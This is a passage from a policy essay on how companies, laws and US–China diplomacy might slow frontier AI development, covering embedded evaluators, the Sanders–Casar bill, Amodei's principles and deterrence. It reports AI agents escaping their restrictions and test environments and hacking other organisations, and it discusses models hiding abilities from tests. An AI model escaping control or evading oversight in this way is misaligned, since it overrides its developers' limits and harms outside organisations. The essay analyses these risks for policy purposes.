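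Evaluators had worked under tight restrictions, too. METR (2026) disclosed that it signed a confidentiality agreement when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Outsiders had therefore already examined unreleased models, but Amodei proposed that they stay and see much more.

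Within days of his essay, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have full control over what they wrote, do no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depended on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

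Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. IT之家 reports that six METR staff got company equipment, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto its reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

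OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside organisations. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with limits on publishing what employees tell them |
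| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with no publication of results on internal-only models |

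Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI decides whether Transluce may see anything beyond the agreed material, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

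In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not keep Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as satisfying the White House accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and Mowshowitz thought it might well do so. The accord's standard was thus easier for OpenAI to meet than the one Altman, its chief executive, had set 17 days earlier. Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

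Google tried a different kind of outside testing in August, before Hassabis endorsed Amodei's plan. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that used cryptographically secure computing environments to make tests of private models more trustworthy. Google does not appear to have announced any embedded evaluators by early December.

On 6 December the White House said that all six signatories of the accord would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The deadline followed a meeting between the companies and Trump's AI task force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. So the accord produced some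 pressure to act, but only on supervision, and the auditors will have no limit on the pace of development to enforce.

### What the companies would have to agree on

Agreeing in words to slow down was the easy part, and took the companies nine hours. If a government imposed the same limit on everyone, it would reduce both the legal risk and the pressure from investors. But the government would still have to decide what the limit was, and the companies had not suggested a figure.

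The companies could agree to limit how quickly their models' test scores rise. If they halved the recent rate of increase on Epoch's index, from 14 points a year to seven, Claude Fable 5.2 alone would have used up more than eight months of the permitted increase. But Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure, and a company could also hold down a model's scores while using a stronger version internally.

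Limits on computing power or on the time between models would be easier to measure, but they would affect the companies differently. A common cap on computing power would most hurt the company with the most chips, while a compulsory gap between releases would most hurt a company that releases often, as Google did that autumn. Each company therefore has a reason to favour the definition that hurts its rivals more, even if all of them sincerely want to slow down.

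Evaluators could help check whatever the companies chose. METR has already estimated the rate of progress inside Anthropic, and since it also works inside OpenAI, it could apply the same method to both without showing either company the other's secrets. That would be better than asking the companies to open their records to each other, because Armstrong and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when rivals know how close they are. METR's work at Anthropic was a step in this direction, since METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk despite Anthropic's redactions and disclose how far those conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

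But the measurements would have to become more precise. The analyses of Anthropic's data differed so widely that, under a limit of 1.5 times the old rate, the company could appear well within it or far above it. Rivals would also need evaluators with similar access at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI before they could be confident that everyone was slowing down.

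## Laws that forbid or delay building

Companies that privately agree to slow down could be sued by their customers. A government can order all of them to slow down and punish any company that refuses, so each has reason to expect the others to comply.

The payoffs from the two-country race give a rough idea of how severe the punishment would have to be. Suppose two companies think as the doubting country did, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and leading the world is worth 100. Each gains 18.8 points by building if its rival holds back, and 19.6 if its rival builds too. Holding back is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the law lowers a builder's expected payoff by more than 19.6 points. If officials catch four violations in five, the penalty has to exceed 24.5 points. A smaller penalty would be enough if officials also stopped the training run, because the company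 would then lose the prize too.

A smaller penalty can deter a company that fears the technology. The fearful country held back if it was more than 37 per cent confident that its rival would too. An average penalty of 5 lowers that figure to 23 per cent, and because the rival faces the same penalty, there is also more reason to expect it to hold back. Some executives say they would hold back if their rivals did. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A national law could give him that assurance about companies in the same country.

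Officials would have to find a forbidden training run before it finished, because no court could punish a company that already controlled a superhuman agent. They could not rely on the company to tell them in time. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breakout.

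### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to stop or pause development if their technology became too dangerous for their safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

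The bill would permanently ban anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, those that take 10^25 or more operations to train. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

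People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In a summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves them. Adding prison terms is useful because a company can't lose more than it owns, however much harm it risks, and executives might treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

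The condition for ending the pause has little to do with safety research. A government that disliked the law could hire staff quickly, issue weak rules and end the pause, even if researchers had learned nothing about alignment. If the government hired slowly and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25 in about 15 months, and the pause would no longer cover it. The permanent ban, by contrast, would still apply after researchers had learned to align a superhuman agent, unless Congress repealed it.

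Several AI company employees support the bill. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026) cites Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. Their employers have not endorsed a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach".

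### Defining a forbidden system in advance

Gizmodo noted that "superintelligence" is a vague term, and the bill's sponsors have described it in different ways. Their summary includes AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Stan reports that the bill itself covers a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty.

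Suppose a company tells the new department that it plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations. The official reviewing the plan can see how many chips the company will use, what data it has collected and how its earlier models scored on tests. To apply the first part of the definition, she must decide whether the model has to beat an ordinary person or the best specialist, and which tasks count. If the standard were an ordinary person, some models already on sale might be illegal. Even with a clear standard, she would have to predict the scores of a model that does not exist yet. The second part is harder to apply, since nobody could safely test for it even after the model was trained.

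The uncertainty is a particular problem for a criminal law. American courts can strike down a law so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids, and prosecutors often have to prove what a defendant knew or intended. A developer who honestly expected a weaker model might have a good defence, though the model would be just as dangerous as one built knowingly.

The bill partly deals with this by listing "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Officials could look for these in a company's existing models before approving a larger one. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that show such characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. A ban would reach much further. Researchers have already observed some deception in leading models,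 and an agent that writes and runs its own code arguably modifies its own functions, so a strict ban could outlaw systems that people use today.

Counting operations, as MIRI's draft treaty does, would be easier. A moratorium on new data centres, which Sanders has also proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would be easier still, because officials can see a building site. But these limits would stop some harmless systems and, as algorithms improve, miss some dangerous ones.

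Officials could use the number of operations only to decide which companies need permission, and then test each model at intervals during training, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023. The department would then judge a partly trained model instead of relying entirely on a forecast, though it could still miss a dangerous ability that appeared between tests or that the model concealed. The definition of superintelligence would matter less, because the department could refuse to let a run continue on the grounds that it did not understand the risk, without having to prove that the result would be superintelligent.

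### Amodei's five principles

The legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 would forbid less. Companies could keep training more capable models unless an agency stopped them. Parekh notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
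2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each frontier model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
4. **A speed limit.** A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later models.
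5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency blocks models that reach set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, because the agency could stop a training run even without immediate danger. Amodei earlier considered limiting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. He now prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities because they reward a company for making its models safer.

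The proposed speed limit is an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could lengthen substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, contrasts this with the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself. If a company finished training a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would keep it from using that model to develop a better one until 30 April.

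Researchers could keep using the previous model, so the wait would gain less time than one might expect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and also used its modelling, so the two estimates are not independent. Both are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

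Lifland's estimate makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei would apply it only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count. Officials would also need to know what a company's researchers were doing with its newest model. Embedded evaluators could find out, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

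The fifth principle has the same problem as the Sanders–Casar definition, because somebody has to measure abilities and decide when safeguards have kept up. Lifland thinks the state of the science makes contested judgements unavoidable, but he would rather the government made them than the companies. He favours limiting the computing power used for AI research, which is easier to measure. Companies have little reason to settle the details themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposed framework and found that its plan to override state laws was far more complete than its definitions of thresholds or methods of measurement.

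### What could pass

The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for AI legislation and could push a bill through Congress. Parekh writes that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. A law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and in September Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A permanent ban is very unlikely while he is president unless he changes his mind.

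A law like Amodei's has better prospects because it leaves companies free to develop AI by default, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals received little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Hours after he published them, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on AI capabilities but did not propose that the government enforce them. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September.

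The Trump administration is less opposed to controlling AI than its speeches suggest. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group, by August 2026 the administration was regularly preventing companies from releasing frontier models without specifying its criteria. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to replace such secretive decisions. The administration has thus accepted that the government may stop a release. Congress could build on that, but extending the power to training would be a much larger step.

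### Europe's power over the market

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates what companies may sell or put into use in Europe. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

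The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, nearly the same figure that Sanders and Casar chose for their pause. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The Commission can therefore learn about a large model before its training ends, but it cannot refuse permission to train it.

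| | Power over training | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced systems, then requires a charter and a plan | Requires the department's approval |
| Amodei's outline | Requires a risk assessment and lets the government block a run | Requires testing and lets the government block a release |
| EU AI Act | Requires notice of the largest models | Lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model |

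The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. This exemption became important when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such testing. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but neither company had intended its agents to act outside the test environment.

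The Commission can reasonably respond that a company that sells a model in Europe might have to answer for what happened while it was testing that model. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce dangers that arise from development as well as from sale and use. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, which may show how far it thinks its powers extend.

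Even if the Commission wins that argument, its control over building will be indirect. A company that trained a superhuman agent in California and used it only there would probably have no obligations to the Commission. The threat of losing European customers could still make a company more careful, since most developers want to sell their models everywhere. But that threat would have little effect on a company that expected its agent to be worth more than the European market, or on one that lost control of the agent before offering it to anyone.

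### Objections to a national law

One objection to restricting AI is that people would die as a result. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. His reply is fair for specialised medical systems, most of which need far less than 10^25 operations to train. It is weaker for general-purpose models that could speed up many kinds of research at once, because the bill would delay the best of them.

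Others suspect regulatory capture, the charge Sacks had made against OpenAI and Anthropic. Rules can protect established companies by making it expensive for anyone else to compete, and OpenAI's interest in overriding state laws makes the suspicion reasonable. Amodei's outline would guard against some of this by exempting smaller companies, letting states pass stricter laws, and leaving companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him about the states and liability in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the rules would apply to a smaller company as soon as it caught up with the leaders, who by then would have had years of practice dealing with the agency. The Sanders–Casar bill is harder to explain as capture, since the largest companies would lose the most from it, though its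 charters could also protect whoever received them first.

A third worry is that development would move abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. A company leaving the country would have to move its staff and find enough advanced chips, and the American government could restrict chip exports to its new home. The bill makes such controls part of American policy and directs the new department to work with the State Department to seek a worldwide ban.

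An American slowdown might also delay foreign developers, even though they would not have to move to avoid American law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from American ones by training on the outputs of their models and by stealing algorithms and weights. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This would slow a follower but would not stop one that could make progress by itself, and no American law can give Hassabis the assurance he wanted about other countries.

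## The United States and China

American law does not apply abroad, and Chinese companies are the most likely to continue if American ones slow down. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and AI took up more of the conversation each time.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump's visit to China in May helped make AI part of the two countries' strategic dialogue, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), which calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Chinese and US officials discussed AI in September, shortly before Xi's return visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024,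 when Joe Biden was president.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the official results. Under the seventh, the two governments would set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel. CBS found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

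The two presidents wanted different things from the talks. Xi proposed that they work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded keener in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

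Two days before the Shenzhen summit opened, the channel was still little more than an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The report's summary of Trump's remarks does not mention AI. Trump later said the two had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. On the day of the meeting, he told the other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump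 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This rule is much narrower because it would let a drone choose its own targets in a minor action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Voice of America found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks.

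| Subject | What is on record |
|---|---|
| AI Dialogue and incident channel | Both governments announced them in September |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent said in a speech that he expected it |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi called for it, according to China's written account |
| People's involvement in military decisions | Bessent described it in an interview |

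The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Control without restraint

None of these commitments would stop either country from building a superhuman agent. A government can sincerely promise to keep AI under human control and still train the most powerful system it can, if it believes its engineers will be able to control it. AI companies already do both. The understanding on military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not apply to a training run in a commercial data centre. It also would not restrain an agent that had escaped its makers, because that agent would not be acting on anyone's orders.

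The incident channel is useful only after an incident has happened and somebody has noticed it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out in July, and no hotline could have carried a warning before then. The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A prompt call from Washington could help persuade them otherwise, at least if the channel had a record of honest use.

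Xi's phrase could become more demanding if the governments agreed on what it meant. Nobody knows how to control a superhuman agent, so a requirement that AI always remain under human control would prohibit building one until somebody does. Neither government has drawn that conclusion, but diplomats often start from words that both sides have already accepted. Requiring a developer to show that it could control a system before training it would shift the burden of proof to the developer.

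### Chinese views on losing control

Chinese documents show that the idea of AI escaping control is at least familiar in China, though American commentators often assume that China does not share their fear. The economist Noah Smith, for example, subtitled a September essay with the advice that "we need to make CHINA properly scared" (Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

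The Chinese government has used Xi's phrase since October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI that always remains under human control. A year later, a national standards committee published a far more explicit AI Safety Governance Framework as guidance for Chinese companies. Its list of possible future dangers included AI that acquires outside resources by itself, copies itself, seeks power and tries to seize control from people. Carlsmith and Yudkowsky worry about the same dangers. A second version of the framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

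Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. The signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to a ban on recursive self-improvement, but it leaves a large gap, because a company whose staff approved each step without understanding it would arguably comply.

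It is hard to tell how much these statements would affect China's actions. A country that is behind has an extra reason to favour limits, because they would restrain the leader most. Chinese companies also release the weights of many of their best models, and Roytburg describes Beijing as using them to court the rest of the world. Nobody can recall a model once other people have copies, so releasing weights conflicts with keeping a model under control. American companies have not set a much better example, since several warn of extinction and keep building.

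The documents are evidence that Chinese officials have considered the danger, but they do not show that the officials fear it enough to accept a loss. A government could show how much it fears the technology by making a sacrifice, such as letting outsiders inspect its largest data centres, but neither country has offered to do so.

### Amodei's ladder

Global coordination is the third step of the plan Amodei published in September. He described reaching it gradually, through a series of possible agreements with China, each more ambitious than the last.

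The easiest kind of agreement for the two governments is a ban on narrow uses of AI that are dangerous to both, because each country gives up very little. Biden and Xi had already reached one in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Bessent described is of the same kind, though it covers more kinds of military action.

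Under a more ambitious agreement, both countries would test models for dangerous abilities before release. Bessent's exchange of testing methods would be a start, since the two sides need a shared way to measure those abilities before they can apply a common standard. But the exchange wouldn't oblige either side to use the methods. Testing before release also comes too late for the dangers that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally.

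The top rung of the ladder is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, like the waiting period that Amodei later proposed for American law. It would be the only agreement on the ladder to restrain building, and the hardest to check, because inspectors would have to know what researchers in Beijing and San Francisco were doing with their newest models. American companies have only begun to give American evaluators the kind of access employees have. They and DeepSeek seem unlikely to give it to the other country's evaluators soon.

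A ladder lets the governments practise. If each reported a few minor incidents honestly, they would have some reason to trust each other's reports of serious ones. The nuclear regime grew stronger in a similar way, but that took about three decades. Amodei's September warning about swarms of agents covered only the next six to twelve months. At one modest understanding per summit, the two countries would probably reach the top rung well after the danger he wants it to prevent arrives.

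People could also mistake easier agreements for progress towards an agreement not to build superhuman AI. A country can agree to keep people in charge of missile launches without giving up anything it wants, so its agreement is weak evidence that it would also slow down research that it expects to decide the competition.

### How much time a lead buys

Amodei argues that until there is an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He thinks those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding and, if nothing went wrong, could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

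If China's pace does not depend on America's, American companies can delay the most advanced systems by the length of their lead and no more, however they spread out the slowdown. Suppose China is nine months behind and American companies halve their speed. China then gains half a month on them every month and draws level after 18 months. In that time the Americans have made nine months of progress instead of 18, so they have delayed the most advanced systems by nine months. If they stop completely, China draws level after nine months and the delay is the same.

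The research group Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That is consistent with Amodei's upper limit of six to twelve months, but both figures are rough. Tests of public models miss unreleased ones, and Bauschard objects that countries can lead in some areas and trail in others. For example, China might use AI in more factories while an American model solves harder mathematics problems.

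The lead in hardware is much larger. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reports, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent thought China was probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips.

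A site with 7 per cent of the capacity needs about 14 times as long to do the same work. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the smaller site would need about a year and a half to be able to do what the largest can do today. If they improved threefold, it would need nearly two and a half years. Both periods are longer than the lead in models, for several possible reasons. Comparing the largest sites ignores how many others each country has. The best models also don't necessarily need the largest site, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Chinese companies can also make good use of the hardware they have. TechNode reported in December that Huawei's chips were already handling a substantial share of the traffic for one of DeepSeek's models.

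Another reason, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues pointed out, is that Chinese companies copy American ones. This weakens Amodei's claim. Suppose that half of China's progress comes from following American advances and slows when they do. If the Americans halve their speed, China slows to three-quarters of its previous speed. It then gains only a quarter of a month on them every month and takes three years to close a nine-month gap. By then the slowdown has given the Americans 18 extra months, twice their original lead. Better security would help for the same reason, because a company that stops thieves from taking its algorithms can develop new ones more slowly and still keep its lead.

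Nobody knows the actual proportion, and it would fall as Chinese researchers learned to make more advances on their own. Even the generous case gives only a year and a half, which is within the "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, no plausible lead is long enough, and the United States will probably need an agreement with China whatever it does at home.

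He would therefore reverse Amodei's order. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. A pause would show seriousness through a real sacrifice, which neither side has yet made. It would also use up the American lead, so the negotiators would have perhaps six months to a year before they had to admit failure.

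### What the winner would control

Amodei sets this limit because he believes that letting China lead would be worse than taking more risk at home. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds a contradiction in the argument. Amodei warns in his writing on safety that AI may escape human control, yet when he writes about China, he treats the same AI as a weapon that obeys whichever government owns it.

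Amodei allows for the first possibility, since he expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks. But if nobody can yet control a superhuman agent, an American company that builds one first gains nothing, and neither does anyone who depends on it for protection. An American lead is valuable only if the company slows down and spends the extra months learning how to control what it builds.

It might be better for a careful country to build a dangerous system than for a reckless one to, but that depends on how much care reduces the risk. If American precautions cut the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent, the case for building it first would be strong. If they cut it only to 45 per cent, the case would be weak, and most of the benefit would come from persuading both countries to wait. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Much of his disagreement with Lifland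 is about whether anyone will know within a year or two how to make those choices.

Bauschard also questions whether a model with better test scores would bring military dominance by itself. People still have to mine the minerals for drones, manufacture the parts and train the units that use them, and China is strong in manufacturing. This is reassuring about a small lead, but less so about a superhuman agent, which might help with most of those tasks.

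A very large American lead also has dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that help preserve the lead, but Chinese leaders may find it hard to trust an offer of cooperation while they are subject to those controls.

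### Restraint by threat

Some strategists think the fear of attack could itself hold the two countries back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

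Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that no great power would allow a rival to build a superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it lost control, so other states would have reason to wreck the project first. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, perhaps by having an insider spoil a training run. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb it. Data centres are large and easy to damage, so a government that expected this response would have little reason to start. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that something like this deterrence already existed, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly how they would respond and by keeping data centres away from cities.

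The threat of attack is attractive because it could restrain a country without requiring trust, or even agreement about the danger. Without such a threat, the doubting country in the two-country game should race whatever its rival does, because it expects to win safely. But suppose a successful attack would return it to the shared order and make it lose another 10 points in ruined equipment. It should then hold back if it thinks the attack has at least a two-in-three chance of succeeding.

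Those odds depend on the attacker finding the right target in time, an objection the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government might miss a breakthrough that needed little new hardware, or mistake harmless work for a bid for superintelligence and attack for no reason. Such doubts are less dangerous in nuclear deterrence. Launches are fairly easy to see, and enough submarines would survive a surprise attack to retaliate, so each side can wait until it is sure. But a country trying to stop a superintelligence project has to strike before the project succeeds, and the less it can see, the earlier it will be tempted to strike.

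It is also unclear what would provoke an attack. Companies in both countries use AI to speed up AI research, and the shift to full recursive self-improvement may be gradual. Even experts with inside access could not tell to within a few months when Anthropic crossed its own threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

The threat might also lead its target to make sabotage harder. A government that expected an attack would have good reason to bury, disperse or hide its data centres, and to finish the work faster. It could also keep copies of the weights elsewhere, so destroying a building would delay the project without ending it. The attacker would then have to strike again, each time against a country with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubted that either country would lightly do that over computer research, and the threat won't deter anyone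 if it isn't believable.

Defenders of the proposal can reply, probably correctly, that an imperfect threat is better than none, and that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it. This makes the incident channel more important than it looked in September, since a government that finds intruders in a data centre would need to learn quickly whether they were foreign agents or escaped software. It also suggests that threats would work better in support of an agreed limit than as a substitute for one. MIRI's draft treaty uses them this way, as a last resort against a violation that its members have defined in advance. A country that knew exactly which training runs its rival would attack could avoid those runs and continue its other research without expecting an attack.

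## How long to wait and what the wait is for

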